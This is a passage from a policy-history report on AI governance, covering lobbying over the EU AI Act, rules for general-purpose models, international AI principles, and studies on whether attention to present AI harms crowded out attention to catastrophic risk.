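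The community lost most where police and border agencies wanted to keep a technology. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi said that "some human rights safeguards have been won", but called the rules on biometric surveillance and profiling "at best lukewarm", as Truthout reported. She objected that the EU had taken steps to legalise live face recognition for the first time. Liberties, a civil-liberties network, described the Act's bans as "riddled with loopholes".

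Companies also won an important exception. A developer whose system falls into a high-risk area can avoid the duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares work for a person to check. Access Now blamed lobbying by industry and governments for this "filter", which the Parliament's legal service had criticised. Employers have similar discretion under New York's hiring law.

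### Who met the lawmakers

Members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI by mid-January 2023. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of these meetings and civil society for about 13%. Google had the most, with 28. The consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14, and EDRi had 11. So a few advocacy groups had about as much access as large companies, although industry as a whole had far more.

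Access also depended on party. The centre-right and liberal groups held 61% of the meetings with companies but only 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil-society meetings.

The imbalance grew during the final negotiations. Between January and October 2023, two thirds of MEPs' meetings on AI were with companies and trade associations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Companies and trade associations also had 84 of the 97 recorded meetings with senior Commission officials. Civil society groups had 12, and Google alone had 10.

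These figures come from an organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it worked from public records. The records are incomplete because most MEPs did not have to report their meetings, and their assistants, who often draft amendments, never had to. Counting meetings also measures access rather than persuasiveness. Rights groups won bans on emotion recognition at work with far fewer meetings, while the face-recognition ban failed mainly because governments wanted the technology for their police.

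### Why the first draft had no place for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal regulated a system according to its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider states. Recruitment was on the high-risk list, so a company selling software to rank job applicants would have to check its data, document the system and provide for human oversight.

A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 can rank job applicants, write advertisements or translate a letter, and its developer does not have to name any of these as its purpose. Under the proposal, such a model was therefore not high-risk when its developer released it. If a small firm then built a recruitment tool with the model, the duties could fall on that firm, even though only the developer knew how it had trained the model. Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole in *General Purpose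 AI systems in the AI Act*.

The gap was partly deliberate. According to minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission had thought a definition of general-purpose AI unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". That reasoning came as much from the Act's product-safety model as from its ethics. Timing also contributed, because OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020, after the White Paper had already set out an approach based on use.

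### How general-purpose models entered the text

General-purpose AI first entered the draft Act in November 2021, when Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council. A new Article 52a created an exemption, stating that putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring that system under the Act. Whoever adapted the system to a high-risk purpose would become responsible.

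People concerned with the long-term future disagreed about whether this was bad news. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, the person who started it celebrated that general AI was "on the table" for an important government. One participant thought no regulation was better than rules written for narrower products. Another thought the part on general purpose AI was no more relevant to aligning AGI than the rest of the Act, because the definition covered ordinary image recognition and translation.

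FLI wanted developers to carry duties. Its 2021 feedback asked the Commission to assess a system's risks as a whole instead of classifying it by a single use. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, gave the example of software that the Act would regulate when it graded students but not when it recommended biased teaching materials. In May 2022, Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered draft articles. Developers of general-purpose systems would have to:

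- meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible;
- assess foreseeable misuse and check regularly for new risks;
- submit to an assessment involving an outside body before putting a system on the market.

All three would be useful against a dangerous advanced model. But in this paper FLI wrote about GPT-3's bias against Muslims, a chatbot that had told someone to commit suicide, leaks of personal data, and the cost of compliance for small European firms. It did not mention extinction, AGI or loss of control, although it had put "catastrophic or existential risks" in the Asilomar principles.

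FLI took the argument about small firms from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI. Virginia Dignum, who co-founded ALLAI, had reportedly threatened to leave the AI HLEG over its passage on long-term risk. In June 2022 an FLI researcher also wrote an opinion piece with a fellow of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) argued that excluding general-purpose systems endangered both fundamental rights and safety.

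This could be pre-emption, since an organisation founded to prevent catastrophes had to argue in terms of present harms. It could also be ordinary coalition-building, or a sincere belief that the present harms were reason enough. FLI's views were public, so it had little need to hide them, and in March 2023 it openly called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

FLI's effect on the text is hard to establish. FLI reported that Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, had suggested a version of its proposal to cover general-purpose systems by default, but it did not claim to have persuaded him. France, which took over the Council presidency in January 2022, proposed duties for developers of general-purpose systems in the same month that FLI published its draft articles, so the timing does not show that one led to the other.

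### Who resisted

Companies opposed the French proposal. In a paper Schyns describes, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft wrote to the Council presidency that it saw no need for a section on these systems. The US government warned that such duties could be "very burdensome" and in some cases impossible. Some member states also wanted general-purpose AI left out.

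The Council compromised in December 2022. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would work out which ones at least a year and a half later. In Parliament, the Greens and the Left proposed treating any system with undetermined uses as high-risk, while the conservative ECR group wanted to exempt general-purpose systems.

Industry lobbyists used the Act's risk-based approach, which had been developed around present harms, to argue against regulating powerful models. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that broad rules on general-purpose AI defied "the logic of the EU's risk-based approach", and in 2023 Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate applications rather than the technology. This is some of the best evidence for pre-emption, but the lobbyists had a financial interest in the argument, and the proposals they opposed were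 mostly not about catastrophic risk.

Fairness advocates wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI. Mozilla (2022) warned that the proposals could shift the burden of compliance from the original developers to the smaller companies adapting their models. In an April 2023 brief published by the AI Now Institute, researchers led by Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West, Timnit Gebru and others wrote that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and must not be exempt. EDRi's Sarah Chander later complained that Parliament's rules for these models did not go far enough.

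ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made general-purpose models an urgent subject, and the final Act has a separate chapter on them. Developers of the most capable ones must test them for "systemic risk", reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act's introductory text lists possible dangers, including help with chemical and biological weapons and difficulty controlling systems that do not follow human intentions.

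An ethics-led law therefore did not exclude the catastrophic-risk community. FLI and CSER could both comment on the proposal, FLI found allies among rights advocates, and the final text included dangers they had warned about for years. But the early categories made advanced models harder to cover. Lawmakers could not simply add these models to the list of high-risk uses, so they had to write a second set of rules based on what a model can do. They did so less than three years after the first proposal, but only after ChatGPT's release gave them a reason to.

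### The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

In May 2019, the OECD adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. A group of more than 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, civil society and universities prepared them. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Under the safety principle, AI systems should work properly throughout their lives and pose no unreasonable risk, but the text does not mention AGI or catastrophe. Even the first Trump administration, which disliked regulation, supported the principles. The OECD added only in 2024 that people should be able to override or safely shut down systems that behave in undesired ways.

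UNESCO appointed 24 experts in 2020 to draft its recommendation, which government representatives then negotiated. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, though the United States was not a member at the time. On surveillance, it went further than the OECD text, stating that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It also advised against leaving life and death decisions to AI systems. Its discussion of the long term focused on how AI could change people's understanding of their own experience and agency, not on the risk that AI might escape human control.

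Neither document is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, wanted a treaty that would be. It set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible, and a second committee began negotiating one in 2022. The organisation's mandate limited the subject to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which did not clearly cover the risk of human extinction. Civil-society groups took part as observers, but in January 2023 governments moved the drafting into a group that excluded them. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024.

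The three bodies produced similar lists despite having different members and procedures. None of them had a reported dispute over long-term risk like the one in the AI HLEG.

### The AI Act in late 2026

The EU has postponed the part of the AI Act that the AI ethics and fairness community influenced most. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028.

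The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The first draft left out general-purpose models, yet the rules for them took effect more than two years before the rules for the uses the draft was written to control. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the amending law also banned AI that creates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

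Critics disagree about whom the delay serves. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blame heavy lobbying by technology companies for the wider set of changes to EU digital law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only bought time.

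Part of the official explanation is that technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The rights groups had warned in 2021 against leaving political decisions to these private organisations, in which industry has most of the influence.

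## Did attention to present harms crowd out attention to catastrophic risk?

Attention to present harms seems unlikely to have crowded out attention to catastrophic risk on a large scale in the United States. The evidence comes from counts of official documents and messages, and from experiments on how legislators and the public respond to different warnings about AI. Economic growth took up far more of the federal government's attention to AI than ethics did. But none of these studies tracked officials' attention to present harms and catastrophic risk separately between 2016 and 2022, so a smaller effect remains possible.

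### Ethics in federal AI documents

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had listed on its AI website as its key strategic texts. The documents, about 2,300 pages in all, included strategies, technical reports, budgets and requests for public comment. Schiff tagged paragraphs that framed AI as a matter of innovation (growth and productivity), ethics or geopolitics. He called a frame dominant in a document if it appeared there more often than either of the others.

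| Frame | Documents using it (of 63) | Documents it dominated |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Nearly every document mentioned ethics, but many did so only in an introduction or mission statement and included little about it in their specific policies. Officials also tended to treat ethics as a way to get AI adopted. The Department of Commerce, for example, warned that people might be slower to accept a system they suspected was biased.

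Schiff also counted the policy problems that officials named. The most common was the need to realise AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and "value alignment" together made up only about 16% of the total.

The documents rarely mentioned the scandals that had made present harms newsworthy. Only ten cited a scandal, disaster or protest connected with AI, while 40 cited events such as a technical advance or a military development. Warnings about advanced AI, like those from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, were also "hardly present".

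If officials had a fixed amount of attention for AI, innovation took much more of it than ethics did. The study is limited, however, because Schiff did all the coding himself, most of the documents came from the executive branch, and the government chose which ones to list. He also had no separate frame for catastrophic risk. "Value alignment" can apply to existing or advanced systems, so the 16% may include some concern about catastrophic risk.

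### Ethics in Congress

Members of Congress gave ethics a larger share of their attention. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected their Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019, public messages with the hashtag #AI, and New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to identify three frames, and a message could contain more than one.

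| Source | Items about AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| Public | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| New York Times | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because a long article is more likely than a short message to contain a keyword from each list.

The topics changed quickly over the period these averages cover. In early 2017, almost none of the messages from Congress about AI were about ethics, but by the end of 2019 about half were, more than were about innovation. The share about competition with other countries grew from almost nothing to about a quarter.

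The keywords can't show whether this growth was the beginning of crowding out, because the ethics category could include messages about catastrophic risk. The ethics keyword list covered unemployment and included "human control" and words beginning with "safe", "threat" and "fear". A message calling AI a threat to human survival would count as ethics, as would one about racist software.

Congress paid very little attention to AI at the time. Members sent about 1.1 million messages over the three years, and only about one in 750 concerned AI. More than half of the members who used Twitter never mentioned it. Attention to catastrophic risk could have grown by displacing almost any other political subject, without reducing attention to biased software.

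### Whether the public led Congress

Schiff also tested whether Congress was following public opinion. He counted each group's messages by week, removed long-term trends, and checked whether members of Congress wrote more about AI in weeks when the public did.

In weeks when the public was unusually active (one standard deviation above normal), Congress sent about 1.5 more AI messages than its weekly average of 6.7, a rise of 22%. Messages about innovation rose 20%. Messages about ethics rose 13% and those about competition 4%, but neither increase was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. Congress had little effect on the public in return. A second model, which used messages from earlier weeks to predict later ones, gave similar results.

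The public therefore seems to have led Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on ethics. If so, Congress's growing attention to AI ethics probably had more to do with other influences, possibly advocates, researchers and news events.

This conclusion is tentative. An outside event, such as a product launch, could have prompted both groups to write in the same week. Congress averaged only about two messages a week on ethics, so the model could easily have missed a real effect of 13%. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to be typical of the public, and Schiff suspected they were more interested in innovation than academics and campaigners working on ethics were.

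### An experiment on state legislators

An experiment can show whether a particular way of presenting AI makes officials pay attention, which counting messages can't. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email nearly all US state legislative offices, more than 7,300, in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. A message contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and it emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

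One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI.

Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, compared with the background message. Legislators responded to ethics as much as to economic competition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) also reports that this was true of both parties, and that offices in states without any AI legislation were more likely to engage.

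Clicking on a link takes little effort and doesn't commit a legislator to anything, so the experiment is weak evidence about votes. It does show that advocates of action on present harms could get the attention of legislators who were new to the subject. None of the six emails was about catastrophic risk. A story about losing control of advanced AI might have drawn as many clicks as the one about Williams, which would suggest that the catastrophic-risk community had missed an opportunity. Or legislators might have ignored it, which would suggest that the community's message was less likely to interest them.

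### Experiments on the opposite claim

Most research on whether one AI risk distracts from another has tested the more familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, for instance, replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Before that editorial, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues.

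Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated effects of AI.

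The headlines about existential risk worked as intended, raising ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes, compared with the control group, were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
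| AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| How likely they are | 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter | 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Researchers who run many tests will get some striking results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. After that correction, only the +0.18 in the first experiment was statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from a distraction effect. The −0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

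In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The qualification is fair, because the experiments were unlikely to detect a slower or more indirect effect. Participants answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas an official might read about one kind of risk for years. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose which risk to cover.

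### What the experiments imply about officials before 2023

The experiments tested whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms, which is the reverse of the claim considered here. They also took place after ChatGPT's release and measured public opinion rather than the work of officials.

The direction of the effect matters most, because even if talk of extinction does not reduce concern about bias, talk of bias could still reduce concern about extinction. Participants considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, and people may be more likely to hold on to a strong concern than a weak one when they hear about something else.

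One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate risks. Their main analysis concerned the headlines about existential risk, but other researchers could use the published data to test for crowding out, by comparing the immediate-risk group's ratings of existential risk with the control group's. The result would still only describe the public in 2024.

In the experiments, headlines about existential risk did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. This weakens the common assumption that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. The finding probably applies to what officials privately worried about, but it is much weaker evidence of how they divided their working hours.

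Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for the lack of attention to catastrophic risk. They argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. If this was also true before 2023, catastrophic risk might have received little attention even without competition from present harms. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed.

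Surveys of officials are rarer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation over the coming decades. Many were unsure how it would affect discrimination or the chance of a war between great powers. They generally felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and did not expect to make any soon. Such officials had hardly started to work on present harms, so that work can't have crowded out attention to catastrophic risk.

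Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, and by 2023 most Republicans surveyed were in favor. But the survey can't show which risks persuaded them. One of its policy questions was about making AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", which combines the concerns of both communities.

### Whether the two subjects rose together in the media

News coverage offers another test. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched US news from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. They looked for four frames: competition, an economic gold rush, a world without work, and "killer robots". The "killer robots" frame is the closest to catastrophic risk. It was mainly about autonomous weapons, but its search terms also included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity".

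The killer-robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. By 2020 it was the least common of the four frames, appearing in 0.2% of AI articles, compared with 1.3% for competition.

Attention to present harms probably did not cause this decline. The peak came a year before ProPublica published its COMPAS investigation and three years before *Gender Shades*. Imbrie and colleagues link the peak to publicity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. The economic gold rush frame grew in the following years and peaked in 2018.

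Coverage of a subject can also grow while its share of AI coverage falls. The study counted 96 uses of the killer-robots frame in 2020, compared with an average of 53 a year for the whole period. The frame's share fell because journalists were writing far more about AI in general. Officials who read the news in 2020 could therefore have come across more articles of this kind than in a typical earlier year.

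Imbrie and colleagues did not measure coverage of bias and only noted it as a possible frame for later research. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) separated present risks from long-term ones in opinion articles from Swedish newspapers. Of 318 articles published between 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, they judged 74 to be about it. Three academics read these and classed 31 as mainly about short-term risk (concrete present problems), 11 as mainly about long-term risk (hypothetical or existential dangers), and 32 as not mainly about risk.

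Both kinds of article became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, but the short-term kind increased more. This fits the view that a surge of interest in AI brings more attention to both subjects, although the numbers are small and most of the increase came after the period this report covers. Each article could have only one label, so the count doesn't show how many articles covered both concerns.

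Of the 74 articles in the Swedish study, 11 were mainly about long-term risk. People in universities or industry wrote all of these, and one mathematician wrote four. Politicians and NGOs wrote none. Computer scientists also wrote none, though they wrote 13 of the articles on short-term issues. Coverage of catastrophic risk in Sweden therefore depended on a few writers outside computer science, which could explain its low profile without any crowding out. One of the articles in the sample, co-written by a member of the research team, had the translated title "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems".

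### Scarce time or shared concern?

People who expect crowding out point to limited legislative time. Passing a bill takes more of that time than introducing one. According to Hatz and colleagues, American state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, but only 14 became law. A member of Congress could easily have introduced bills on both face recognition and advanced AI, but the two might have competed for the same committee's time.

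The opposing view is that concern about one AI risk tends to raise concern about others. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts that one concern sometimes distracts from another but argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. This is plausible, since an official who learns about biased software also learns that AI can fail in ways its developers did not expect. A government that sets up an AI office to deal with discrimination also has staff who can later study other dangers. Political interest in AI can also grow quickly: the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both safety standards and protections for citizens and workers.

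Each view probably fits a different stage of policymaking. Scarce attention matters most once officials are drafting a major law, because they may not reopen it for years. Few AI bills got that far in the United States between 2016 and 2022. AI was a minor subject in Congress, and present harms could raise its profile without taking much legislative time. Crowding out is a more serious possibility in the European Union, where officials were drafting the AI Act by 2021. But lack of time did not keep AGI out of the AI HLEG's guidelines, since the group discussed it more than any other subject.

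### The measurement that is missing

To test crowding out properly, researchers would need to measure how much attention officials gave to present harms and, separately, to catastrophic risk in each year from 2016 to 2022. They would have to report amounts as well as shares, because catastrophic risk's share of attention could fall while the amount grew, as happened with news articles about killer robots.

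Researchers could also compare legislatures and agencies that took up biased software early with those that took it up late or not at all. If present harms crowded out catastrophic risk, attention to catastrophic risk should have fallen or grown more slowly in the bodies that started early. If concern about one risk encourages concern about the other, attention to catastrophic risk should have grown faster there. Researchers would have to allow for other differences, since a government with more technical staff might take up both subjects sooner.

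Schiff's 63 federal documents would be a practical place to start, because he has already tagged the paragraphs on safety and value alignment. Another researcher could sort those paragraphs into ones about existing products and ones about advanced AI. Twitter messages would be less useful, because Congress sent so few about AI that most weeks would probably contain none about catastrophic risk.

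## Why did governments act on present harms first?

Before 2023, governments' AI policies addressed bias, privacy and transparency but mostly left out the risk of losing control of advanced AI. There are four explanations in which the AI ethics and fairness community played a large part, and each predicts something different about the earliest policies.

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
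|---|---|
| Researchers could measure present harms | Officials acted on harms with published figures, and acted later or less on the others |
| Equality and data-protection law already covered them | Regulators and courts acted first, using statutes they already had |
| The community had organised groups, lawyers and funders | Policy followed campaigns and money |
| Its principles suited economic growth and companies | Officials adopted the cheap demands and dropped the costly ones |

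All four are partly right. But they are better at explaining which present harms governments acted on than why catastrophic risk was missing.

### Harms that researchers could measure

Some government actions clearly followed a measurement. The White House cited ProPublica's COMPAS figures within five months of publication, and the figures inspired New York City's task force on automated decisions. The guidelines also fit the prediction, because they favoured principles that engineers could test.

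The timing fits this explanation less well, because the White House warned about discriminatory software in 2014, before any of the best-known studies. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), Kate Crawford of AI Now and the law professor Ryan Calo, who had helped to organise the White House workshops, complained that there were still "no agreed methods to assess the sustained effects" of AI in places such as hospitals and courtrooms.

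Some AI ethics researchers wanted to know what systems did to people over time, which an error rate doesn't show. One example was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well for most patients but recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma made them more vulnerable. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training data as people who had needed further care. To understand the mistake, a researcher had to know the hospital's admission rules as well as the program's accuracy.

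Incidents may have influenced officials more than statistics did. Stix and Maas credit well-publicised cases of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance with changing policy. Their examples include Illinois's law on AI analysis of job interviews and a Californian law that requires some bots to disclose that they are not human. San Francisco's ban on face recognition also fits this pattern, since the supervisors cited no error rates. But few of the federal documents that Schiff analysed mentioned such cases, so incidents can't explain most of what the US government wrote about AI ethics.

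Before 2023, there were no measurements of catastrophic risk from AI and no victims. That made governments less likely to act on it, though officials were willing to act on present harms with fairly little data.

### Laws that already applied

Campaigners in Britain could challenge government software under existing equality law, without published error rates. From 2015 the Home Office used software that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged it in court, and the Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before a judge had ruled.

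Other early actions also built on existing law. The Dutch data-protection authority ruled against the tax authority under existing law, Illinois added its AI rules to a human-rights statute, and New York's hiring audits use a ratio from 1978. Existing law also applied to AI outside fairness. Baum (2016), a researcher on threats to civilisation, pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that old transport laws already covered self-driving cars.

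Existing law is a weaker explanation for the new statutes. Officials who think equality law already covers biased software have a reason not to write another law. Cities banned face recognition largely because few rules limited how the police could use it. The EU based the structure of the AI Act on product-safety law, which barely addressed discrimination.

For catastrophic risk, though, the gap in regulation was large. Regulators could fine a company for misusing personal data, but none had a duty to stop a company from training a system it might lose control of.

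### Money, lawyers and campaigners

Both communities were small and short of money in the mid-2010s. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published estimates of what organisations spent specifically on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines. The figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017):

| Year | Estimated spending |
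|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

In 2014 almost all of the money went to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of programme. The estimates are rough, especially for companies, where AI Impacts assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher.

On the ethics side, donors launched the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund in January 2017 with $27 million, more than the total for the four years in the table. GeekWire reported that $10 million came from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and another $10 million from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million. Later that year, nine organisations received grants meant to strengthen civil society's voice in how AI developed, according to MIT Media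 Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*.

These figures are not directly comparable. The $27 million was for several years, while the table shows annual spending. It also covers only one fund and leaves out what the ACLU, EDRi and other older groups spent on AI from their own budgets. Some donors gave to both communities. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI, gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation a grant in 2016 that was partly for AI governance.

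The balance of funding changed in 2021, when the Future of Life Institute alone received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million. Government agendas changed little between then and ChatGPT's release, although catastrophic risk should have risen quickly if money decided what governments worked on. Britain's strategy of September 2021 did mention catastrophic risk, but it was published too soon for the donation to be a likely cause. Money takes time to have an effect, so the lack of early change doesn't rule out an influence after 2022.

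The way the catastrophic-risk community spent its money probably mattered more than the amount. AI Impacts estimated that total spending doubled in 2016, while budgets for strategy, the work closest to policy, grew by only about 20%. Organisations also did little public outreach, largely because they were "stepping carefully" to avoid presenting the issue in an unhelpful way.

Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy came late. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) lists 22 grants that were almost entirely for AI governance. Fourteen of them date from 2020, after the AI HLEG and the OECD had published their principles. Most recipients were universities, think tanks and individual researchers. The ethics side, by contrast, had lawyers who could sue government departments and campaigners who could bring crowds to council meetings.

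### Something to ask for

A campaign also needs to ask for something specific. The ACLU could give San Francisco a model ordinance, whereas people worried about catastrophic risk were often unsure what governments should do.

Open Philanthropy modelled its idea of success on arms control. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, two American foundations paid for research on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped draft a law that paid for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

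Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of AI policy goals in 2020 because it often could not tell whether a policy would help or do harm. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the programme, called this problem "sign uncertainty". In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. A second grant has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which halves the expected value to 40 − 20 = 20 units.

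Academic work from the same community was no more specific. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) described the qualities that a good policy should have, but not provisions that officials could put in a bill. They argued, for example, that everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence should receive a share of the benefits, and that governments should be able to act unusually fast. In a 2018 revision, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that turning these aims into concrete policies would "require further work".

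Even slowing AI down was an unusual proposal. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published on 22 December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, argued that the idea at least deserved consideration. Katja Grace's impression was that people working on AI safety usually dismissed it without much thought. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute publicly called for a pause.

### What companies could accept

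The fourth explanation best predicts how governments responded to present harms. Officials readily adopted fairness and transparency as general principles, often presenting them as a way to get people to trust and use AI. They were much less willing to accept demands that threatened a product or a police power. For example, the AI HLEG dropped its "red lines", New York City did not make its agencies publish source code, and the EU kept exceptions for police face recognition.

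But companies could accept cheap measures against loss of control as well. Crawford and Calo described two of Google's responses to criticism, neither of which threatened its business. In 2015 the company adjusted its image-recognition software, which had labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Google also proposed a "red button" that researchers could press if an AI system seemed to be getting out of control.

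MIRI's 2016 requests to the White House were mainly for research, which was at least as compatible with economic growth as an audit of hiring software. If compatibility with business had been enough to make governments act, they would have funded much more research on long-term safety than they did. Companies had reasons to avoid discussing extinction publicly, but no reason to oppose research grants.

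### Explanations that need no ethics community

Governments might have neglected catastrophic risk even if nobody had studied biased software. Officials thought advanced AI was remote. The White House said in 2016 that it was decades away, and even Open Philanthropy accepted that such issues were "beyond the planning horizon of most actors". Officials also saw no policy tools they could use, since no agency licensed or inspected powerful AI systems and there was no accepted test for dangerous ones. And the people who feared advanced AI seldom asked governments to do more than fund research. If these explanations are right, catastrophic risk should be missing from policy even where fairness advocates had little influence, as was largely the case with the US security commission. It should also enter policy quickly once AI looks powerful and advocates have specific proposals, as happened in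 2023. The British government is an exception, because it took the risk seriously in its 2021 strategy, before either condition held.

### Autonomous weapons as a comparison

The case of autonomous weapons helps separate the effect of evidence from the effect of organisation. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and they were largely a future danger when the United Nations began discussing them.

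In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The following April, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By November 2013, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, had agreed to discuss the subject. They first met on it in May 2014, seven months before the first fairness workshop. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017.

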